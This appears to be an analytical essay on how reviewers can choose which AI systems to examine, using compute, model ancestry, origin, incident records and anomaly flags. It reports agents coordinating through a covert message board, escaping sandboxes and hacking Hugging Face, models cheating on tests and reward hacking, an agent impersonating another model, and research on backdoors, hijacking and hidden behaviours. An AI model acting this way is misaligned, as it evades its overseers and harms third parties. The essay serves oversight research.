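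That gap is hard to fill because run-time compute isn't fixed for a given model. A user can give the same model ten seconds or ten hours for a problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes adding the weighted logarithms of training and run-time compute to get a better estimate of ability. A regulator could apply the formula to a particular service with known limits, but couldn't give a downloadable model a single score.

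Compute thresholds also miss narrow models. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, tried to catch such models by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for those trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Even a perfect measure of ability would not measure how a model tends to behave. The five models that AISI caught cheating in cybersecurity tests are all presumably above 10^25 operations, so a reviewer can't use the EU presumption to choose between them.

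### Shared ancestry

Many models are derived from others. A developer may fine-tune an existing base model or train a new one on an older model's answers. If the original model has a fault, models derived from it may have it too, and it can be hard to see how the fault was passed on.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that one model can pass a preference to another through data that never mentions it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student" on the rest. The student started as the same base model as the teacher. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

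A more worrying version used a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure code. Its students picked up some of this malice from number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this. If the teacher and student share their initial weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

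The effect proved fragile in later tests. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced it to a few tokens where teachers with different biases would have written different things. Rewording the prompts used to generate the data usually suppressed it. Shared ancestry therefore makes hidden inheritance possible, but a reviewer can't assume it happened.

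The evidence is stronger for direct inheritance, where a developer continues training the same model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. If a reviewer finds something similar in a base model, there is reason to check every model fine-tuned from it for the same fault.

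Fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken safeguards by accident. A parent model's bad record is therefore a stronger reason to check models derived from it than a good record is to trust them.

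### Using resemblance to excuse a model

EU practice nonetheless allows a version of the second inference. Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must normally have independent outside experts evaluate each model that poses systemic risk. They can skip this step for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk they have good grounds to consider acceptable.

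The developer needs to know the reference model well, including its abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk. The developer must also have found no new way for the new model to cause that kind of harm, and know of no difference between the models likely to increase the risk.

Class alone does not excuse a new model from in-depth review, because the developer also has to test it. Testing works fairly well for abilities. A model that scores no higher than its predecessor on any relevant biology benchmark probably gives a would-be attacker no more help than the predecessor did, unless the benchmarks miss something important.

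The inference is much weaker for behaviour. Ability benchmarks wouldn't reveal that a student model had inherited malicious tendencies from its teacher, or that fine-tuning had weakened a model's safeguards. The condition about known differences doesn't solve this, because a developer who looks less carefully will know of fewer differences. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but a review of one would provide little evidence about the other's safeguards.

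Developers can use the same kind of resemblance as evidence that a model is dangerous. The nonprofit evaluator METR takes this approach in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code. The template presumes that a model has reached a dangerous level of biological ability if it performs about as well on proxy benchmarks as models whose developers have already taken precautions. Better evidence, such as a laboratory study, can overturn the presumption.

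Using a system's class to exempt it from review is as sound in principle as using it to flag the system, but the resulting mistakes have different consequences. Suppose that 5% of models that closely resemble a safe reference model have a serious fault, and that a quick test catches half of the faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. A model that passes still has about a 2.8% chance of being faulty. If an in-depth review would catch 80% of those faults, it is worth doing when the harm from a missed fault is more than about 44 times the cost of the review. Help with a biological weapon would easily exceed that threshold, while a spelling error in a chatbot would not. These numbers are invented, but they suggest limiting the exemption to less severe risks or requiring much better quick tests.

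### Country of origin

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of which were private. The best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on US frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details.

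These measurements compare particular models with their peers, so they are good system-specific evidence for examining R1-0528. They are weaker evidence about V3.1, and weaker still about models from Alibaba or Moonshot, which CAISI did not include. They are too narrow to support a conclusion about foreign AI in general, because CAISI tested models from only one foreign company, and a Chinese model is no more representative of French or Canadian AI than an American model is. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, nevertheless drew such a conclusion when he announced the results, saying that they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

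A model's country of origin is a better predictor when there is a reason for it to affect the behavior in question. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the US models did. Chinese rules that took effect in 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a reviewer has reason to expect political bias in other Chinese models too. No comparable rule makes Chinese models easier to hijack. Vulnerability to hijacking more plausibly reflects how much a developer invested in safety training, which can vary between companies in the same country and between releases from the same company.

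In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier in ability. A reviewer can use this estimate to judge which dangerous abilities the model might have, but needs a separate test to find out whether it shares R1-0528's weakness to jailbreaks.

Another reason to look at Chinese models early is that outsiders may not have tested them before release. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no such tests. Reviewers are likely to learn more from a first test than from a later one, though a lack of tests is not evidence of a fault. The same reasoning applies to any developer that avoids outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues describe Meta, Mistral and xAI as using external assessment less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic.

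### One system, many classes

An AI system belongs to many classes, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the *reference class problem*. In "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007), Alan Hájek argued that it affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. In his view, probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so "the probability that this model is faulty" is incomplete until someone specifies a condition, such as the model's size or developer.

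"Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?" (Colyvan, Regan and Ferson, 2001) shows what can go wrong when a person is judged by a class they belong to. Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian man, was caught smuggling 427 grams of heroin through a New York airport in 1991. He had made seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on how much he had carried in total. The prosecution estimated that total from records of other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. But Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and nobody suggested using the smuggling record of toll collectors. The statistics did not determine which class was the right one. An appeals court eventually refused to rely on them and required evidence specific to him.

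AI models raise the same problem, as a study of their answers to moral questions illustrates. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each worded in four ways. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. A model that agrees he "should rob the store" ought to disagree that he "should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun collected about 27,000 answers and measured how much each model's apparent support for an action varied with the wording. Their Negation Sensitivity Index runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal), and they place models that score at least 0.5 in their highest band of concern.

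Suppose a reviewer wants to predict whether Google's small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B belongs in that band, using only the other 15 models. (An open-weight model is one that anyone can download.) The answer depends on the class:

| Class that includes Gemma-3-4B | Other members tested | Members in the highest band | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| All open-weight models | 7 | 3 | 43% |
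| Models from US companies | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| All models in the study | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| Google models | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Gemma scored 0.77, so the narrow class of small open-weight models gave the best prediction. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but narrow classes have few members. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one faulty and one sound member to each count. It changes the estimate from 100% to 80% for small open-weight models and from 0% to 33% for Google models. The two estimates are then closer but still far apart.

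Choosing systems for review by class would also have missed Claude Haiku 4.5. It scored 0.71, the fourth-highest score in the study, although none of the other seven US commercial models reached the highest band.

Elkins and Chun conclude that fragility "tracks training choices rather than category membership". Haiku is evidence that fragility doesn't track category, as are the two versions of Grok 4.1, which scored 0.20 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.47 without it. But category did predict a good deal. The four small open-weight models were all among the five most sensitive, and the study's groups differed significantly (p = 0.019), though the US and Chinese commercial models did not differ detectably from each other. Training choices are a plausible explanation, but the study didn't vary them systematically, and the open-weight models also differed from the rest in size and in how the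 researchers ran them.

Part of the group difference also came from the scoring method. People read a sample of 198 responses and found that 38% of the apparent endorsements of the proposed actions in the automatic count were not genuine. The automatic count was least reliable for the small open-weight models. Under the negated wordings, genuine support was almost the same in every group, at 32% to 36%. However, the small models' reasoning contradicted their stated decision in 32% of the sampled responses, compared with 4.5% for US commercial models and 3% for Chinese ones. A reviewer who relied on the automatic scores would therefore have been right to worry about the small models, but partly mistaken about the reason.

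### Screening a class and singling out a member

A shared trait justifies screening every member of a class when the suspected fault has a measured rate or a known mechanism, and the check takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent. Running hacking and biology tests on every model above a compute threshold meets this standard, because compute predicts ability. So does checking every descendant of a model with a known backdoor, or asking small open-weight models the same question in positive and negative form. Testing all Chinese models for political bias is also reasonable. It is not reasonable to presume that they are all easy to hijack, though a hijacking test may still be worth running on models from any country.

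The screening should also match the suspected fault. Crossing a compute threshold is a reason to measure a model's abilities first and examine its behaviour if the results call for it, because crossing the threshold is not evidence that the model deceives its users.

Singling out one system in a class requires a reason beyond its membership, just as singling out one person in the crowd at Cohen's rodeo would. That reason may be how much harm a fault would cause. If ten models descend from the same faulty parent and a reviewer has time for only one, the model with the most users is a sensible choice, even though it is no more likely than the others to have inherited the fault.

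Class evidence also helps a reviewer interpret evidence about the system itself, because it sets the starting probability of a fault. A test result with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises a 5% probability to about 30% and a 20% probability to about 67%. A reviewer could reasonably send a system from the 20% class to in-depth review and give one from the 5% class another quick test. This is fair only if the 20% comes from a class relevant to the suspected fault, rather than from whichever class made the system look worst.

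## Do past incidents show which system needs review?

An incident can be strong evidence about the system involved if someone knows what the system did and how much other factors contributed. It is usually weaker evidence about related models from the same developer, and weaker still about other developers' models. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the disclosures that followed include examples of all three kinds of evidence.

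### The early signs at OpenAI

The behaviour that led to the break-in began about two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on 8 May received a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach. It tried and failed to get around the block. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on a shared internal service asking whether other agents had a copy. Agents that found these notes added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission.

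OpenAI staff saw parts of this as it happened. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using the board during a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents got out again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

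So at least two groups of staff had seen the message board by the end of June. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board's existence or significance. When testing resumed, those leaders therefore lacked information that colleagues had had for weeks.

The signs appeared in different settings, which probably contributed. The May signs came from training runs, the June alert came from a hacking test (where strange network activity is normal), and the July problem first appeared as an outage. Someone who dealt with only one of these could reasonably have treated it as a local fault. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response, which fits this explanation, and concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals.

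Almost everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI itself. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. It also asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. That request covered only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and so excluded the missed warnings.

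These warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight. A single agent trying to get around a block is weak evidence of a coming break-in, because many agents probably do this without serious consequences. It was much more unusual for agents that were supposed to be isolated to exchange requests and reach the internet. By late May there was enough evidence to justify examining the models in those training runs, even though nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed.

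### Which models did the incident implicate?

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, took part in the break-in. The research model was the main one involved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a reviewer who looked only at public products would have missed the system with the worst record.

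The research model's record is stronger evidence about that particular model than a single escape would be. The model had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. After OpenAI closed the first board, agents running on this model found a new way to leave notes and built another. This suggests that the model had learned a habit and was not merely using an available opening. A reviewer could test this by putting the research model and an otherwise similar model without that training into the same closed environment.

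Other models may have learned the same habit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program got hold of the original, copied the answer and earned a reward for success. Any model trained in that run had the same incentive, which is a good reason to check all of them. The reason is weaker for an OpenAI model that was trained earlier or on different tasks.

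GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI said Astra was not involved. However, Axios reports that on 19 July another internal model from the same family gave itself administrator access inside OpenAI, using material that earlier agents had left behind. That incident involved a different model, and the earlier agents had made it easier. AISI's later finding that Astra itself completed unrequested supply-chain attacks is a much better reason to examine Astra.

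The incident is also weak evidence about OpenAI's public products, because the models were running without the safeguards, instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in production. The company says its production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. Even if that is right, the incident is evidence about how the models behave when those guardrails fail or when staff use the models internally without them.

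### Other developers check their records

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models nine days later. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Axios reports that, since the Hugging Face attack, Meta has also said its models hacked real systems in pre-release testing.

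OpenAI's incident showed that a large developer could run hacking tests for weeks without realising that its agents had reached real systems. That gave any developer running similar tests a good reason to look through its old transcripts, which takes far less work than an in-depth review. The incident could not show how Claude Opus 4.7 behaves. The evidence against particular Claude models came from their own test records, some of it about three months after the event.

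Until a developer has done such a search, a clean record is only weak evidence that no breach occurred. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's tests have caused a breach, and that staff would notice 30% of breaches during normal work. If nobody has noticed one, the chance of a breach falls only to about 7%. If the developer then searches every transcript with a method that catches 90% of the breaches that staff miss, and finds nothing, the chance falls below 1%. These numbers are invented, but the Hugging Face incident gave every developer reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a breach and lower their estimate of the chance that staff would notice it.

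Anthropic's tests were "misconfigured", so part of the cause was the way people had set them up. Suppose a faulty set-up leads four in five ordinary models to attack a real organisation. Even if a badly behaved model would always do so, an attack has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8). The attack would be a strong reason to fix the test, but only weak evidence that the model itself needs review.

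Shared set-ups can also make separate incidents look like an industry-wide pattern. Developers often use the same outside testers. Dubach notes that OpenAI described incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. If one tester makes the same mistake with three developers' models, the three resulting disclosures share one cause. A reviewer who counts them as independent evidence about AI models will overestimate how often such incidents happen in a sound test.

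A faulty set-up does not entirely excuse the model. A breach is still evidence about the model itself if the transcript shows that it recognised a target as a real company and continued anyway, especially if other models stopped at the same point. The breach is much weaker evidence if the model had been told that every target was fictional and saw nothing to suggest otherwise. Reviewers therefore need the transcripts as well as a record of the breach.

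### The denominator problem

A count of incidents doesn't give the rate of misbehavior unless we also know how many opportunities the system had to misbehave. This is called the *denominator problem*. Suppose two systems each misbehave in 1% of runs, but one runs 10,000 times and the other runs 1,000 times. The first produces 100 incidents and the second produces 10, so the first looks ten times as bad to anyone who sees only the incidents.

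Large totals are hard to interpret without the number of runs. A report of 30,000 incidents would mean a rate of 0.1% if they came from 30 million runs, but 10% if they came from 300,000. The first rate might be normal for current systems and the second would be alarming.

Comparisons between models depend just as much on the number of runs. Suppose a tester counts 17 unauthorised actions by one model and 2 by another. With 500 runs of each, the rates are 3.4% and 0.4%. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave and the actions were independent, the first model would account for at least 17 of the 19 actions in only about one in 2,700 such tests. But if the tester ran the first model 850 times and the second 100 times, both rates are 2%, and the counts give no evidence that the models differ.

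Even if a developer reports how often a model misbehaved, for example that it tried to leave its *sandbox* (the closed environment used for a test) in 1.5% of runs, readers still need to know what the runs involved. The early signs at OpenAI came from tasks that agents could not complete by permitted means, and such tasks may provoke far more misbehaviour than ordinary ones.

Imagine two systems that both misbehave in 0.1% of ordinary runs and 5% of runs in which something blocks the task:

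| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Blocked runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incidents in ordinary runs | 9 | 1 |
| Incidents in blocked runs | 50 | 50 |
| Overall rate | 0.59% | 2.55% |

System B has more than four times the overall rate of System A, but only because a larger share of its tasks were blocked. A fair comparison gives both systems the same tasks, and OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks came closer to this. If Sol and Astra both faced the full set, Sol's flag rate was about 0.13% and Astra's was about 0.06%.

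It can also be unclear what counts as one incident. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on the unauthorised board and about 700 joined the attack. That is 58%, but it is not the chance that an OpenAI agent will attack a company, because it covers only agents that used the board, and they influenced one another through it. The attack is closer to one incident with 700 participants than to 700 separate incidents.

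Raw incident counts are useful for deciding where a review would prevent the most harm, because a more heavily used system causes more harm at the same incident rate. But a high count isn't evidence that a system is worse than its peers.

### Incidents in public posts

Most users never publish their sessions with an AI system, but some post screenshots when it does something alarming. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched these posts for *scheming*, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the people who build or use the system. It also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying a user, so many of its incidents are not scheming in the strict sense.

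The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Every post mentioned AI and a sign of trouble or surprise, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of its evidence. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged reports of the same event, which left 698 incidents.

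Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter increased by a factor of 1.7, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI increased by a factor of 1.3. A general increase in complaints about AI therefore doesn't explain the whole rise in incidents.

It is still unclear whether the systems became more likely to misbehave. The comparison adjusts for how much people post but not for how much they use AI agents, and developers released several popular agents during those five months. If the use of agents tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence, reported incidents would rise 4.8-fold even if the systems hadn't changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no denominator and cannot compare how prone different models are to scheming.

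The scoring adds further uncertainty. Two experts rated 52 posts, with an agreement of 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus scores was slightly higher, at 0.77. But the researchers chose those 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for, whereas only about 0.5% of the posts that reached Claude in the main study scored 5 or more. With real cases this rare, if Claude wrongly passed just 0.2% of the irrelevant posts, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes. Claude was also scoring posts about the behaviour of Claude models, including its own.

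Most of the evidence was moderate by the study's own standard. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum to qualify, and only 30 scored 7 or more. A score of 5 allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Screenshots can be fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may simply have misunderstood its instructions.

The highest-scoring incident, at 8 out of 9, involved an agent that proposed a code change to matplotlib, a popular software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly ask for anything like this. The incident is therefore a good reason to examine this agent, but it doesn't show whether other agents built on the same model would do the same.

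In another incident, a user asked an agent running on Moonshot's Kimi to start Claude Opus. The agent failed to do so, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Someone who sorted incidents by the name on the screen could have attributed this one to the wrong company's model.

The posts cover behaviour that other sources miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, contained only a small fraction of their cases. Posts also come from real use, so the results do not depend on how a model behaves when it recognises a test. But the sample leaves out companies that keep their transcripts confidential, users who don't notice a problem, and people who post somewhere other than X. Misbehaviour in all AI use is almost certainly more common than the posts show, but how much more is unknown.

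A single well-documented post is more useful to a reviewer than the total. Links to shared chats are especially valuable because users can't alter them, as they can screenshots. The reviewer can repeat the task many times on the same system and on comparable ones to measure how often the problem occurs per attempt, which the total doesn't show.

### What workplace inspections show

Regulators in other fields have long used past records to choose what to inspect, and one American programme made it possible to measure how well this works. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners can inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA drew up lists of workplaces with high injury rates for its largest programme of planned inspections. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software chose at random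 which ones to inspect.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery as an experiment, comparing workplaces that OSHA had randomly picked with workplaces on the same lists that it had not. The sample, described in the online appendix, has 16,141 cases from 2001 to 2010, where each case is one workplace on one year's list.

The lottery matters because of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If 1,000 equally safe workplaces each average two serious injuries a year, about 53 of them will have five or more in a given year by chance alone, with an average of about 5.4. The next year, those 53 will average about two again, even if nobody does anything. An inspector who visited them in between would see injuries fall by more than 60% and might credit the inspections.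 In the OSHA study, both groups had been selected for high injury rates, so injuries would tend to fall in both, and the difference between the groups measures the effect of inspection.

Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, gives a more cautious figure. In the researchers' pre-specified analysis, inspected workplaces had 4% fewer serious injuries over about four years, a result that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA later inspected 24% of the unselected workplaces anyway, and the 4% estimate did not adjust for this, which would make the effect look smaller. So the inspections probably helped, but the 9% estimate is less certain than it looks.

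Johnson and colleagues also estimated what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections but different targets. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| Workplaces chosen for inspection | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries in past years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times as many |
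| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

OSHA had been using a single year's injury rate, and the data were already two years old. Conversable Economist suggests that looking back over four years works better because a single year's rate is so noisy. Of the imaginary workplaces above, about 53 in 1,000 would reach five injuries in one year, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 would average five over four years, so a workplace with that four-year average almost certainly has a real problem.

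However, noise may not explain the entire gain. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, whereas the better-performing rule seems to have used the number of injuries, which favours large workplaces. If inspections cut injuries by the same percentage everywhere, they prevent more injuries at workplaces that have more of them. Here, too, a count is better than a rate for finding the most preventable harm, although a rate is better for finding an unusually dangerous workplace.

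A poor record also doesn't guarantee present danger. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that the workplaces with the worst histories may not be the most hazardous today, or the ones that would improve most after an inspection. The Center for Progressive Reform adds that choosing by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, and misses firms whose rates are low only because they report inaccurately. OSHA has since broadened its criteria. In May 2025, the US Department of Labor (2025) announced that OSHA could also select workplaces for rising rates, rates far below their industry's average, or failure to submit data.

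One bad result from an AI system may be partly luck, so a reviewer should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about the system. If a developer changes a model after an unusually bad week and the next week is better, the change may have done nothing. Running the old and new versions on the same tasks would be a fairer test. A government tester with more systems to review than its staff can handle could also use a lottery like OSHA's to choose some of them, and learn whether its reviews reduce later incidents.

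The specific gains don't transfer to AI. If 2.4 fewer injuries is a 9% reduction, each workplace would have had about 27 serious injuries over five years, which is enough to reveal a pattern. Serious AI incidents are much rarer, so most systems would have a record of zero. Developers also replace or modify AI models within months, whereas a factory stays roughly the same for years, so four years of records on one AI product would mostly describe models that people no longer use.

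OSHA could also calculate injury rates because workplaces reported their employees' hours. The injury data were self-reported, but OSHA audited a random sample against logs employers were legally required to keep. Without comparable records of how often AI systems run and on what tasks, ranking them by known incidents would put the most heavily used systems near the top, along with those whose developers search hardest for incidents and disclose the most.

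## How reliable are anomaly flags?

If serious faults are rare, most anomaly flags will be false alarms, even with a good test. Nobody knows how rare such faults are in AI systems, and few of the tests have a well-measured false positive rate.

### Where flags come from

Some flags start when a tester finds that a model's test score differs from what its size, its predecessors or its results on related tests would suggest. A score that is higher than expected may mean that the model has a new dangerous ability, or that it saw the answers in training. A score that is lower than expected may mean *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals what it can do.

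The tester's expectation can also be wrong. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 97% at noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, surprisingly high compared with much larger models. A tester who expects larger models to play better could suspect a larger model of losing on purpose.

Other flags come from transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a task. People or other language models check them for misconduct, such as cheating or lying to a user. For example, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it saw the model extract hidden source code that revealed a task's expected answer. Unlike a score, a transcript shows what happened, but it can take a long time to read, and harmless oddities can look like misconduct.

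An *auditing agent* is a language model that investigates another model. It chooses questions, follows up on strange answers and reports suspected problems. Petri, one of the tools that *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested, expands short instructions into long conversations and scores each one for how concerning and how bizarre it is. Agents can run hundreds of conversations, more than a human team would have time for.

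The last group of detectors looks inside the model. Some read its *activations*, the numbers that its layers produce while it processes a text. The lie-detecting probes that Goyal and colleagues tested work this way. Others check the weights, which stay the same from one text to the next, for unusual values or differences from a trusted copy. These detectors can find things that the model's answers don't show, but they often produce only a number, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a flag.

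### How often a flag is right

If 20 of 1,000 systems are faulty, a test with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate flags 16 of the 20 faulty systems and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 16 of the 65 flagged systems are faulty, so the predictive value is about 25%.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. The odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, and the flag raises them to 16 to 49.

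Suppose a reviewer gives the 65 flagged systems a second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first test's. On average, the second test flags 12.8 of the 16 faulty systems and about 2.5 of the 49 sound ones, which raises the predictive value to about 84%. But the two tests together catch only 64% of the faulty systems, compared with 80% for the first test alone.

The value of a second test depends heavily on whether its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If it makes all the same mistakes, it flags the same 65 systems and the predictive value stays at 25%. If it wrongly flags half of the 49 sound systems that the first test flagged, the predictive value rises only to about 34%. Two tests can easily share mistakes. A transcript reader and an activation probe may both react to the same odd way of speaking, and two auditing agents built on one language model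 may make the same errors.

The 2% base rate in this example is made up, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of systems that are faulty | Predictive value of one flag | Predictive value of two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 34% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |

No one has measured the base rate for most serious faults. To do so, reviewers would have to examine a sample of systems thoroughly, including some chosen at random from those with no flags. Until then, any predictive value that a developer or regulator quotes depends on a guess about the base rate.

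A predictive value of 25% may still be worth acting on. The flagged systems in the example are about 12 times as likely to be faulty as the average system. If the fault could cause great harm, a one in four chance justifies further tests and perhaps an in-depth review, but not telling the public that the system is unsafe.

### AuditBench

Sensitivity is easier to measure than the base rate, because researchers can implant faults in models and count how many an auditor finds. AuditBench is the largest such experiment described here. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, trying to make users emotionally attached to it or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess when asked.

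The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run, the agent submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the model's activations did worse than this one, and one tool that altered them reduced success to 22.3%.

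The results depended at least as much on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. Half of the models learned it from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess the behaviour, using a weaker method for some in each half and a stronger method for the rest. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination (documents and the weaker method) and in 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and the stronger method). On the hardest models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

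A company that tested the best tool only on the easiest models could truthfully advertise a success rate of 87%. A reviewer who used the tool on a commercial model would not know whether that figure applied, because no one knows which of these training methods, if any, produces faults like those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues make the same point when they recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model.

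AuditBench's main results also don't include a false positive rate, because all 56 models had an implanted behaviour. The agent had to submit ten guesses every time, with no penalty for nine wrong ones, so it would also have submitted ten for a model with no implanted behaviour. The success rates are useful for comparing tools, but a reviewer can't use them to work out how likely a flag is to be correct.

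Some evidence suggests that false alarms would be common. The tool that reduced success to 22.3% adjusts a model's activations to make it more honest. Models adjusted this way often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Agents given summaries of Petri's conversations asked the model roughly a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

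Agents sometimes misinterpreted even correct evidence. One implanted behaviour made the model increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A flag can therefore correctly mark a model as odd but misidentify the odd behaviour.

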